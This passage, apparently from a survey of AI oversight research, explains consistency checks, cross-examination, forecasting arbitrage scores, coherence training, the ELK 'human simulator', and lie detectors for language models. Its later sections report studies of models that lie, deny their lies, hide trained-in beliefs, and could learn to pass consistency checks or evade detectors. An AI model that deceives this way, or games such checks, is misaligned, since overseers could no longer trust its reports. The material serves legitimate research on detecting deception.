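Combining the check with repeated sampling worked better than sampling alone on all four datasets. The AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the check to three samples raised the AUROC by 0.092 to 0.164. Bottman and colleagues describe this as a comparison at equal compute because the check and the three samples each take three calls, but the combined method uses both and so makes six. The comparison with ten samples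 is fairer, since the combined method makes 13 calls against 10. The gains there were smaller but still clearly above zero on every dataset.

These results might arise simply because the composed route is unstable on hard questions, in which case the check would be another form of repeated sampling. To test this, Bottman and colleagues had each model answer the second subquestion ten times and measured how well the answers agreed. Once they accounted for the other signals, this agreement did not help predict correct answers, while the direct comparison still did.

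For models that reason at length before answering, the researchers split each question using the model's own reasoning. A second model read the reasoning and picked out the first subquestion, the tested model's answer to it, and the question that remained. It rejected roughly 5% to 15% of the reasoning traces because they had no clean split. The tested model then answered the remaining question with the first answer filled in. For example, when asked "Who is the female star in Gone with the Wind married to?", Cogito v2.1 directly answered Clark Gable, her co-star. Its reasoning had identified the star as Vivien Leigh, and when asked the remaining question about her, it named both her husbands, including Laurence Olivier, the expected answer.

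Across five reasoning models, three repeated samples predicted correctness better than the check did, and using both was better than using either alone. But with ten samples, the benefit from adding the check was no longer distinguishable from zero on two of the four datasets. The model could also see the whole question while reasoning its way to the intermediate answer, so the two routes were less separate than in the main experiment. For reasoning models, the check looks useful when added to sampling but should not replace it.

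All these experiments used chains of two steps. The definition covers trees of any shape, but longer chains would probably make conflicts harder to interpret. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a two-step chain without a mistake 90% of the time and a ten-step chain only 60% of the time. Most conflicts on the ten-step chain could then come from mistakes in the composed route, even when the direct answer is right. The experiments also left out the largest commercial models of the time, and current models are considerably stronger than those.

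### When two answers count as the same

Applying the equation for operadic consistency to text requires a rule for when two answers are equal. For example, "two months" and "2" can be the same answer to a question about a number of months. Bottman and colleagues chose the rule according to the dataset. They compared numbers as numbers on DROP, extracted a yes or no on StrategyQA, and measured word overlap on the other two datasets, counting a score of 0.5 or more as agreement.

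Word overlap is a crude measure. In the *Gone with the Wind* example, the composed answer was "Herbert Holman Laurence Olivier", which joins the names of two husbands. If the direct answer had been "Laurence Olivier", the overlap score would have been 0.67 and the pair would have passed as a match, even though the composed answer names a second man.

Madhwal and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to decide whether two answers state the same facts. They told it to accept numbers that differed by up to 5% or 0.5, whichever was more, but to require dates to match exactly. A partial list could match a full one if the question didn't ask for every item. GPT-5.1 gave 31 March 1971 as the opening date of the first Starbucks when asked directly and 30 March through the subquestions, which counted as a contradiction under the rule for dates. Someone who only wanted the year would count the two answers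 as consistent. Stricter rules raise more false alarms but miss fewer errors, so the overseer has to choose a rule that suits the purpose of the question.

The answers requested in both studies were a few words long. An overseer comparing two paragraphs of medical advice would first have to decide which claims in them matter, and neither study tests that.

### Abstaining when the answers conflict

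Madhwal and colleagues compared the direct answer with the composed answers from a single call (*assistive* prompting) and from separate calls (*incremental* prompting). If the composed answer conflicts with the direct one, the system replies "I don't know".

Conflicts were rarer in stronger models. GPT-5.1's direct and assistive answers agreed on 93.6% of questions in the set that was easiest for it and 64.9% in the hardest. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, agreement ranged from 11.4% to 37.6%.

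Two numbers describe how well a conflict works as a warning. *Precision* is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and *recall* is the share of wrong answers that the check flags. With assistive prompting, Madhwal and colleagues report these figures for GPT-5.1 on four of their six sets:

| GPT-5.1, assistive prompting | Bamboogle | FRAMES | Mintaka | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (%) | 86 | 66 | 68 | 75 |
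| Recall (%) | 63 | 52 | 32 | 59 |

When the answers conflicted, the direct answer was probably wrong, but the check still missed between a third and two thirds of the errors.

When the direct and composed answers conflict, abstaining makes more sense than switching to the composed answer. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both answers were wrong in about two thirds of conflicts. In the remaining third, the direct answer was correct about as often as the composed one.

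The obvious alternative, which takes less computation, is to ask the model whether it is sure. Madhwal and colleagues compared the methods by F1, an average of precision and recall that is high only when both are high. Assistive prompting beat "Are you sure?" in 17 of 18 combinations of model and question set. On Bamboogle, asking flagged only 37% of Llama 3.3 70B's wrong answers, whereas conflicts flagged 90%. The exception was GPT-5.1 on CRAG, where it tended to give the same wrong answer by both routes. F1 there was 0.66 for asking and 0.53 for the conflict check, but 0.75 when the system abstained on either signal. The two methods seem to catch partly different errors, which is a good reason to use both.

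Some of the F1 scores are less impressive than they look. The conflict check had an F1 of 0.93 on Bamboogle, but Qwen3-8B answered only 12.2% of those questions correctly, so a system that always said "I don't know" would have scored about the same. The check was still informative, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.50 for a system that always abstains.

The comparison with repeated sampling also depends on how many answers must agree. In the first version, the model answered seven times and abstained only if fewer than four answers matched. This missed most errors, because models often repeat their mistakes. Madhwal and colleagues then tried every threshold and picked the best, which was usually six or seven matching answers. Repeated sampling then beat the conflict check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an F1 of 0.67 against 0.61, but remained behind on the three weaker models. Assistive checking used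 5.6 times as many tokens as a direct answer, compared with 6.5 times for sampling and 1.3 times for asking "Are you sure?"

These results depend on splits that people had checked. To see whether a model could write the splits, Madhwal and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B split questions from all six sets, then inspected 120 of the results by hand and judged 103 (85.8%) valid. GPT-5.1 contradicted itself on only 6.4% of the Mintaka questions when the splits were sound, so if one split in seven were faulty and most faulty splits led to a different answer, false alarms could outnumber real contradictions. Current models probably write better splits than Qwen2.5-72B did, but the acceptable rate of faulty splits also falls as the tested model becomes more consistent.

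### Cross-examination by a second model

A second model can also choose its questions as it goes, the way a lawyer questions a witness to draw out a contradiction. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, built an early version of this. One model, the examinee, makes a claim, and another, the examiner, investigates it in three stages:

1. The examiner reads the claim and writes questions about it, which the examinee answers one at a time.
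2. The examiner reads the answers and asks follow-up questions if it has any, for up to five rounds.
3. The examiner decides whether the claim is correct. If it gives no clear verdict, the system treats the claim as false.

In one example, the examinee claimed that Hera is the Greek god of marriage. When asked who the Greek god of marriage is, it answered Hymenaeus. It also described Hera as the wife of Zeus and the goddess of marriage. The examiner concluded that the original claim was wrong.

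Cohen and colleagues tested ChatGPT, GPT-3 and LLaMA-7B on 1,000 questions from each of four sets of factual questions. ChatGPT and GPT-3 each examined themselves, and ChatGPT also examined LLaMA. They report that the examiner caught over 70% of false claims with a precision above 80%. That summary best matches the results from running each examination three times and taking the majority verdict, which caught 71% to 84% of false claims with a precision of 79% to 88%. In single examinations, GPT-3 caught only 65% to 70% of its own false claims, but even that was far better than asking "Are you sure?", which caught 18% to 36% of ChatGPT's false claims.

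The follow-up questions may have contributed less than Cohen and colleagues suggest. On one set, GPT-3's F1 fell from 78.0 to 68.3 when they removed the follow-ups. But the 78.0 came from taking the majority result of three examinations, and a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5. Most of the difference could therefore come from repeating the examination.

The examiners often split claims into parts without being told to. When the examinee claimed that Edmund was the second oldest of the Pevensie children in the Narnia books, the examiner asked for their birth order, then their ages, then who came second. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations and found such splitting in about 75% of ChatGPT's and 10% of GPT-3's. They suggest this helps explain why ChatGPT did better.

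Cross-examination tests more than consistency, because the examiner decides for itself what the answers show. When ChatGPT examined LLaMA-7B, it could also draw on its own knowledge, and it was much more accurate than LLaMA on all four sets. The examinee also knew which claim it was defending and could see the earlier exchange, so its answers were not separate in the sense of the previous section, which may have made false claims easier to defend. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had given at least one wrong answer during the questioning. For instance, it claimed that an octahedron has eight corners (it has six) and said eight again when the examiner asked for the number.

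Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Examiner*, gave the choice of questions more structure. Their system questions a model about its explanation of an answer, and a program does part of the work:

1. **Extract facts.** The system turns the original question and the model's explanation into triples of subject, predicate and object, such as "Jewish person, was, donating items".
2. **Find patterns.** It looks for triples that connect to one of the possible answers. The preferred pattern is a path, where a fact from the question leads to a fact from the explanation.
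3. **Write the question.** A language model turns the pattern into a yes-or-no question, and the system records the answer that would be consistent with the explanation.
4. **Compare.** The examined model answers, and the system checks its reply against the expected one.

One test question described a charity dinner where a Jewish person was donating items for auction and a Sikh person was handing out flyers, then asked who was giving. The model explained that the Jewish person was giving items, yet chose the Sikh person as its answer. The system then produced a new question from this response, asking whether donating items means the Jewish person is giving, with "yes" as the expected answer.

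In that example, if the model replies yes, it passes because it agrees with its explanation, even though the explanation conflicts with its chosen answer. Villa and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot detect this kind of inconsistency. To catch it, an overseer would need to compare the reply with both the chosen answer and the explanation.

Three people rated each of the follow-up questions to 20 explanations from one model. Top marks went to coherent yes-or-no questions that could reveal a contradiction and came with the right expected answer. The best version of the system earned top marks for 45.0% of its questions (18 of 40), compared with 38.3% (23 of 60) for the best method that used a language model alone. With so few questions, the difference could easily be chance.

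The two methods differed more clearly in how they failed. The system produced no usable question in 30.0% of its attempts, but a program can detect and discard those failures. The language model alone failed that way only 6.7% of the time but wrote many more poor questions. Among the questions each method produced, 64% of the system's earned top marks, compared with 41% of the language model's. Poor questions matter because an overseer who can't recognize one may mistake its answer for a contradiction. The experiment measured only the quality of the questions, not how many contradictions they exposed. The language models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably write far fewer poor questions even without extracted triples.

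### Answers that have to obey a rule

An overseer can avoid the need for a split or an examiner by asking different questions whose correct answers have a known relationship. Fluri and colleagues give the general form. Let $f$ be the model, $P$ a relation between inputs, and $Q$ the relation that must then hold between the correct outputs. The model is consistent if

$$Q\big(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)\big) \text{ is true whenever } P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \text{ is.}$$

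One violation is enough to show an error, but proving that a model never violates the rule is usually infeasible.

Researchers tried comparing answers first on chess, where programs already play better than any human. Someone who can't tell whether a program has evaluated a position correctly can still see when it gives different evaluations to equivalent positions. For instance, if a position has no pawns and castling is no longer possible, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who should win.

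Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network chess program, rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Fluri and colleagues gave it 200,000 random positions without pawns, along with rotated and reflected copies. The ratings of a position and its copies differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases, but by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%. In one serious failure, in a position from a real master-level game, Leela recommended a move while estimating Black's chance of winning at 68%, then lowered its estimate to zero once the move was made. The move let White force checkmate.

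Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before answering reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that repeatedly altered positions to increase the inconsistency found up to nine times as many severe failures as random testing. An overseer of a strong model should probably likewise expect most random checks to pass and the remaining failures to be hard to find without a deliberate search.

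Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on forecasts, with four rules. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to one. Rephrasing a question shouldn't change its answer. Some quantities can only move in one direction, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest. Finally, conditional probabilities must obey Bayes' rule, $P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$. The table gives the share of tests with a strong violation, meaning a score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

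| Strong violations (%) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6 | 10.9 |
| Rephrased question | 30.8 | 12.5 |
| One-way quantities | 42.0 | 16.0 |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6 | 58.8 |

GPT-4 improved greatly on everything except Bayes' rule, and Fluri and colleagues take this as a sign that more complicated checks could keep exposing errors as models improve. Part of the contrast comes from the scoring. The Bayes score is the square root of the difference between the two sides of the equation, so a difference of just 0.04 counts as a strong violation.

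Making a model pass one check did not make it more consistent in general. When GPT-4 was prompted to write out the opposite question and answer both together, strong violations on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations on rephrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and those on Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%.

The rules for comparing answers are less certain in law. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then decide again with each suspect's criminal record made better or worse. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model denied bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was worse. Nearly everyone would call that a mistake, but it violates a principle of fairness, not a law of logic, so the check depends on the overseer's confidence in that principle.

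A second legal test used a smaller model that predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rephrasing a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its decision. But when the researchers rephrased the fact that received the most attention from the model, half of its "no violation" decisions flipped. As with the chess positions, the results depended heavily on which inputs the researchers chose to test.

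### Forecasts that allow a sure profit

Scores on different rules are hard to compare, since it isn't obvious whether a 10-point error on opposites is worse than one on Bayes' rule. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures every violation on one scale, the risk-free profit a trader could make from it.

Suppose a forecaster gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning a presidential election. If those probabilities are treated as prices, a trader could sell the forecaster two tickets for 60 cents each, one for each party, each paying \$1 if its party wins. The trader collects \$1.20 and pays out at most \$1, since only one party can win. The trader therefore makes at least 20 cents whatever the result, without needing an opinion about the election.

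Paleka and colleagues use a slightly different market, in which a trader moves a probability from $p_0$ to $p$ and earns $\log p - \log p_0$ if the event happens, or $\log(1-p) - \log(1-p_0)$ if it doesn't. Assume that one of the two parties must win. The trader's best plan is to move both probabilities from 0.6 to 0.5. On the winning party, the trader loses $\log(0.6/0.5) \approx 0.182$. On the losing party, the trader gains $\log(0.5/0.4) \approx 0.223$. The guaranteed profit is about 0.041, and that is the inconsistency score. For any event and its opposite, with forecasts $a$ and $b$, the score is

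$$-2 \log\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right),$$

which is zero exactly when $a + b = 1$.

This score penalizes an error more when a forecast is close to 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 add up to 1.1, and forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9. Both totals should be 1, but the first pair scores about 0.010 and the second about 0.057. Paleka and colleagues set the threshold for failure at 0.01 so that small random differences don't count as failures.

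The researchers applied ten rules to forecasters built from models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. They used questions whose outcomes were known but came after the models' training data. Even o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed more than half the tests on opposites and on rephrased questions. Because the outcomes were known, the researchers could also check whether consistent forecasters were more accurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes.

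The best predictor in the set of questions from forecasting websites was the rule

$$P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B),$$

with a correlation of 0.92. In a second set, written from news articles, it was 0.71. This rule closely resembles the comparison between direct and composed answers. The forecaster estimates the chance of both events together, then estimates the two parts, and the parts have to multiply to the whole. A version with three events did nearly as well on the first set and slightly better on the second. By contrast, consistency on opposites had a correlation of 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, so forecasters that passed that check more often were, if anything, less accurate on the news questions.

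All ten rules together gave correlations of 0.62 and 0.49, only slightly better than the 0.55 and 0.38 from each model's error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. Scoring the same violations with a method based on a statistical test gave 0.85 and 0.66. Paleka and colleagues say part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. The same is probably true of the twelve-model correlations for operadic consistency.

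An overseer can run these checks long before anyone knows the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 of them on questions that resolve in 2028. But treating the score as a target is risky. They built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusts its forecasts to remove the sure profit. The adjustment made the forecasts more consistent on the rules it used, but not reliably on other rules, and it did not reliably make them more accurate. A forecaster could score perfectly on the checks for opposites and rephrased questions by answering 50% every time.

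## What agreement and disagreement show about truth

In the First Lady example, the model gave four answers: the date, the President, his wife and the direct answer. The conflict showed that at least one of them was false, provided the split preserved the question's meaning.

Agreement proves less than disagreement, because the two answers can share a mistake. Even when both are right, a leaf answer can be wrong. A model that dated the end of the war to October 1945 would still name Harry Truman and then Bess Truman, so its composed answer would match a correct direct answer.

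### Innocent causes of conflict

Answers can conflict even when the model has no false belief about the subject. One cause is ambiguous wording. If an overseer asks whether Paris or Madrid has more people, a model might answer Paris, which is right for the whole urban areas. If the overseer then asks for each city's population, the model might give about 2 million for Paris and 3 million for Madrid. Those figures are right within the city limits, but they make Madrid the composed answer. A bad split, such as the one that dropped "founding" from the European Union question, can also make answers conflict.

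When random variation causes the direct and composed answers to disagree, one of them is false. A model that is right nine times out of ten will occasionally err whether it answers directly or by decomposition. An overseer can measure this variation by sampling answers repeatedly. If the direct answers conflict with each other as often as they conflict with the composed answer, splitting the question probably hasn't revealed anything that repeating it wouldn't.

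### How much a match is worth

Right answers sometimes fail the check for these reasons, and wrong answers sometimes pass it. The value of the check depends on how often each happens. Suppose 70% of a model's direct answers are right. Right answers agree with their composed answers 90% of the time, and wrong ones do so 30% of the time. Over 1,000 questions, that gives:

| | Answers agree | Answers conflict | Total |
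|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer right | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Direct answer wrong | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

Before the check, the overseer should be 70% confident in a direct answer. Agreement raises that to 87.5% (630 out of 720), and conflict lowers it to 25% (70 out of 280). Bayes' rule gives the general form:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{agree})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

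The odds that an answer is right start at 7 to 3. Right answers agree three times as often as wrong ones, so agreement triples the odds to 7 to 1.

If wrong answers also agreed 90% of the time, the last fraction would be 1 and the odds would stay at 7 to 3. The overseer would be 70% confident whether the answers matched or conflicted, so the check would be useless. The check can even be misleading if a model makes its lies more consistent than its honest answers. If wrong answers agreed 99% of the time, a match would lower confidence to 68% and a conflict would raise it to 96%.

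An overseer without an answer key sees only how often the answers agree overall. They agree on 72% of questions in the first case and 90% in the useless case, which looks more reassuring. Overall agreement of 90% could come from a model that is always right, one that is right 70% of the time, or one that is always wrong. To tell these apart, the overseer needs to know how often wrong answers agree, and can learn that only from questions with known answers. In Madhwal and colleagues' experiments, a third to two thirds of GPT-5.1's wrong answers passed the check, but nobody knows whether those rates hold for questions too hard for people to grade.

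Further checks add less confidence if the wrong answers that passed earlier ones tend to pass again. Suppose the 90 wrong answers that passed the first check all come from firm false beliefs, and so also pass when the same question is split a second way. Of the 630 right answers, 90% pass again, leaving 567. The overseer's confidence is then 567 out of 657, or 86%, slightly lower than after one check. If the second split were an independent test, a second match would triple the odds again, to 21 to 1, or about 95%.

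### One false belief behind every answer

A model with a wrong figure for a drug's half-life will probably use it both to answer how long the drug stays in the body and to answer a subquestion about the half-life. An overseer is more likely to expose the error by testing the same fact in another way, such as asking how much of the drug researchers measured in trial patients' blood a day after the dose. Asking a second model may not help if it learned the same wrong figure from the same sources.

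The model in this example is honest because it reports what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy, meaning the correctness of a model's beliefs, and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Shared false beliefs should therefore become less common as models improve, but there is less reason to expect that lies will.

### Coherence as a training signal

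Developers can also make a model's answers agree by training it on agreement. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, called internal coherence maximization (ICM), starts with a pretrained model and a set of unlabeled claims. It looks for a set of true-or-false labels $D$ with a high score on

$$U(D) = \alpha\, \mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D).$$

The first term, $\mathcal{P}(D)$, measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. The second, $\mathcal{I}(D)$, counts pairs of labels that contradict each other, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The search runs as follows:

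1. Give eight examples random labels.
2. Pick another example and have the model label it, with the existing labels as context.
3. Repair any contradictions the new label creates, changing older labels if that scores better.
4. Keep the result if the score rises. If the score falls, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then train the model on the finished labels.

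The logical rules are simple. Two different answers to a math problem can't both be right, and if response A is better than B, then B can't be better than A.

The researchers compared ICM with training on labels supplied from outside, and with an earlier method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), that relies on logical consistency alone:

| Accuracy (%) | Supplied labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
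| Checking math solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| More helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Which blog post a man wrote | 80.5 | 79.7 | not reported |

The supplied labels were correct answers on every task except Alpaca, where each was one crowdworker's judgment. People scored only 60% on the blog posts, so ICM recovered an ability that human labelers could not have taught. The researchers also used ICM to train a chat assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained on Anthropic's production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding.

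Logic can't explain most of this success, as one of the researchers' examples shows. The example has four claims: (1) lying is more harmless than honesty, (2) honesty is more harmless than lying, (3) cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and (4) writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. The labels false, true, false, true are logically consistent, but so are the opposite labels, true, false, true, false. ICM selects the first set only because the pretrained model already associates harmlessness with honesty and correct code.

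*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* gives a theoretical version of this explanation. The most coherent set of answers is the one with the shortest description according to the pretrained model, so coherence training finds the truth when truth is the pattern most natural to the model. To show what happens otherwise, the ICM researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance at identifying the preferred poems.

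A more worrying failure occurs when the model finds a pattern other than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, a method related to ICM that needs less compute, and several other methods on data containing such a pattern. One dataset contained political statements labeled for both factual correctness and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about correctness, almost all the methods produced labels that matched political leaning better than correctness. On math problems, most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy when the prompt described a character agreeing with one of the solutions. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points.

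These experiments used Llama 3.1 models from 2024, and truth may be a more natural pattern for newer models. But sorting statements by political leaning is coherent, so a model trained on those labels could pass a consistency check while answering a different question than the overseer asked. Canavan and colleagues warn that such a failure could go unnoticed until it did serious harm, because people would use these methods where they have no correct labels to test against.

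### The human simulator

A model can also give consistent false answers when it has the correct information. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how ordinary training could produce such a model. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each series of actions, and carries out actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some actions would let a thief tamper with the camera and take the diamond while the video still showed it in place. To predict that video correctly, the AI has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The developers therefore train an extra part of the model, the *reporter*, to answer questions about what is really happening.

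People can label the reporter's training examples only in situations they understand, and two very different reporters would fit those labels equally well. A *direct translator* states what the AI has worked out about the vault. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the person would be mistaken. If the labelers make any mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces the mistakes.

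Splitting the question would not expose a human simulator. Suppose the overseer asks whether the diamond is in the vault, whether anyone has entered, and whether the camera is working. The human simulator would answer yes, no and yes, as a person who had watched the video would. The answers are consistent because they all describe the same mistaken picture. Asking each question in a separate context doesn't help, since the same video leads to the same picture each time. Asking the model whether it is honest doesn't help either. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a model of this kind says it is completely honest, because that is what the questioner is most likely to believe.

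A leaf question would help if the judge could check it without the video, for instance by walking into the vault. Otherwise, the human simulator's wrong answers agree about as often as its right ones, as in the useless case above.

Christiano and colleagues considered a stronger check that compares the reporter's answers across different situations. Suppose two series of actions are nearly identical, but the tampering is obvious on video in only one of them. A reporter that mentions tampering in that case but not in the other is probably a human simulator. To pass the check, a human simulator would have to anticipate which other situations the overseer might compare, and there are exponentially many of these. Answering honestly might then take less computation than any other way of passing the check.

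*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* argues that the reporter could learn to pass whatever consistency checks people can apply without being honest. It suggests that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise the checks would be enough to determine the truth. Cheating could also take little computation, since it depends mostly on how people reason, whereas direct translation may get harder as the AI's own understanding of the world becomes more complicated. The paper calls this argument "very far from watertight" and leaves open that some check might still favor honesty. Because the paper seeks a method that works in the worst case, the argument shows how a consistency check could fail but doesn't estimate how likely real models are to become human simulators.

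### Whether lies are hard to keep consistent

Liars often get caught because a false story is hard to keep consistent. Separate contexts should make consistency even harder for a model, since it can't see the lies it has already told. This is a good reason to expect contradictions when the model has to invent details as it goes, but it is a weaker one for a human simulator, which can work out each answer from the same rule without remembering earlier ones.

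In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence on whether models stand by their lies. They counted a wrong answer as a lie if the model answered the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt. After telling GPT-3.5 to lie, they asked 14 follow-up questions, such as "Are you sure about that?" Without being told to, the model stood by its lies more than 80% of the time. They also trained versions of GPT-3 to lie. One trained only on single false answers stood by its lies 47% of the time. Another, whose training examples also included a follow-up question and a reassuring reply, did so every time, apparently because that one extra exchange taught it to keep denying.

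A denial is easier to keep up than a whole false story, and GPT-3.5 did contradict itself in longer conversations. It often gave the true answer to the original question after the researchers told it that it could stop lying, and sometimes after they asked it a few unrelated questions. The model also had trouble limiting its lies to one topic. When told to lie only about a particular topic, it gave wrong answers to 72% of questions on that topic and 27% of questions on others, compared with 9% when told to be honest. But it never admitted lying, and Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a lying model can often give a reasonable explanation for its contradictions.

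Newer models can keep a secret more selectively. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained two Qwen models to assume that the user was a woman, or a man, and to deny it if asked. One model used feminine forms when translating the user's account of a trip to the bakery into French, then told the user that it had no information about their gender. An overseer who only repeated the question would have got the same denial, but comparing the denial with the translation would have revealed a contradiction. So the most revealing subquestion may be a task that requires the belief the model is hiding. This lie may have been unusually easy to catch, because the researchers had trained the model to act on its secret, and a model that was trying to hide something would presumably be more careful.

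### The unrelated-questions lie detector

Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed a lie detector that works without needing to find a contradiction. After a suspected lie, it asks the model the same 48 yes-or-no questions, whatever the lie was about. Twenty-four concern lying, 10 are factual (such as whether Venezuela is in Asia), and 14 are ambiguous or meaningless, including one about blob fish dancing ballet. The detector asks each question in a separate copy of the conversation, and a simple statistical classifier turns the 48 answers into a probability that the model lied. The researchers trained the classifier on 1,792 examples of GPT-3.5 lying or telling the truth when instructed to.

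On new topics, the detector separated lies from truths almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99. It also worked well on most of the models the researchers had trained to lie. It was less reliable when the model had a reason to lie but no instruction to, as in a role-play where a pet seller has to hide a breed's health problems. The AUROC there was 0.76. On two sets of wrong answers caused by misleading prompts, it scored 0.42 and 0.69. Using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the answers raised these scores to 0.74 and 0.77.

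The detector seems to pick up whether the model is likely to go on lying, since its predictions closely tracked how often the model lied on later questions. When the researchers replaced a truthful model's correct answers with false ones, the detector still gave a low probability of lying. It would therefore miss honest mistakes, which a consistency check can sometimes catch.

Later tests were much less encouraging. Cooney and colleagues retrained a version of the detector for each model they studied and measured its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers. The median was 0.85 on models following a prompt to lie and 0.50, or chance, on models trained to conceal something. Part of that drop comes from where they set the threshold for calling an answer a lie, but the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also fell from 0.93 to 0.62. The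 detector did badly even when a prompt alone made the model hide its assumption about the user's gender, so the kind of lie seems to matter as well as the training. Results on Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark, had also been close to chance in many settings. Cooney and colleagues caution that some models in earlier tests may have come to believe the false statements they were trained to make, in which case those statements weren't lies.

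Asking a model directly whether it lied has had mixed results. In *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, models trained to lie could still recognize their own lies when researchers asked about them separately, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.88. Cooney and colleagues asked "did you lie?" in the same conversation and read the model's internal activity as it answered. This gave a median balanced accuracy of 0.65 on the models trained to conceal something. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a variant that adds a ready-made exchange, in which the model confirms that it answered truthfully, before a detector reads its internal activity. This improved detection on two of three datasets with Llama models but worsened it with Qwen models.

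Developers could use a lie detector in training to penalize lies, but a model might then learn to evade the detector, just as it might learn to look consistent. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) reports that such training reduced deception under three conditions: the detector caught a high share of lies, the model learned from responses collected in advance instead of its own new attempts, and a strong penalty kept it close to its original behavior. Even a very good detector can only score what a model asserts, and a model can hide a great deal without asserting anything false, as a 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes.

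## Building a judgement from many small answers

To reach a verdict and not just a warning, the overseer has to start from leaf answers that someone can vouch for and combine them up the tree. The overseer can then use the composed answer as the judgement, rather than only comparing it with the direct answer.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A snap judgment could easily be wrong, and data on how a design performs takes about ten years to arrive. But the person deciding can ask which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. They can then split the cost question into construction, maintenance and disruption, and the construction question into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. Combining the answers also takes value judgments, such as which risks the city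 should accept.

### Factored cognition and HCH

*Factored cognition* is the idea that people can do hard thinking by splitting it into many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought treats it as an open research question and says it isn't a safety method by itself. Even if it works, someone still has to turn it into a way of training or overseeing an AI.

In Ought's version, each person gets a workspace with one question, a notepad and a budget to divide among subquestions. They can see only the question, any material included with it, and the answers to their subquestions. If a question concerns something large, such as a novel, it includes a pointer that the person can open to read the parts they need.

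*HCH* is the unlimited version of this tree. Paul Christiano coined the name, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of assistants, each of whom is a copy of that person with assistants of their own, and so on forever. Nobody could build it, but researchers can use the answer it would give as a standard to aim for. If that answer would be wrong, an AI that imitated HCH perfectly would be wrong too.

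Even a tree limited to 99 layers below the root is far too big to run. If each person has two assistants, it contains $2^{100} - 1$ people, or about $10^{30}$. Ought points out that automating 90% of the work in an exponentially large tree wouldn't make it practical. A fast model would have to replace entire branches.

### Iterated amplification

*Iterated amplification* is a way to train such a model. Call the person $H$ and the model $X$. Christiano and colleagues write $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the two working together. The cycle is:

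1. **Amplify.** $H$ takes a question and asks a subquestion that would help. $X$ answers it. After a fixed number of subquestions, $H$ uses the answers to write a final answer.
2. **Imitate.** The developers train $X$ to give that final answer directly, without the subquestions. This step is often called distillation.
3. **Repeat.** $H$ takes new questions, now with a better $X$ to help.

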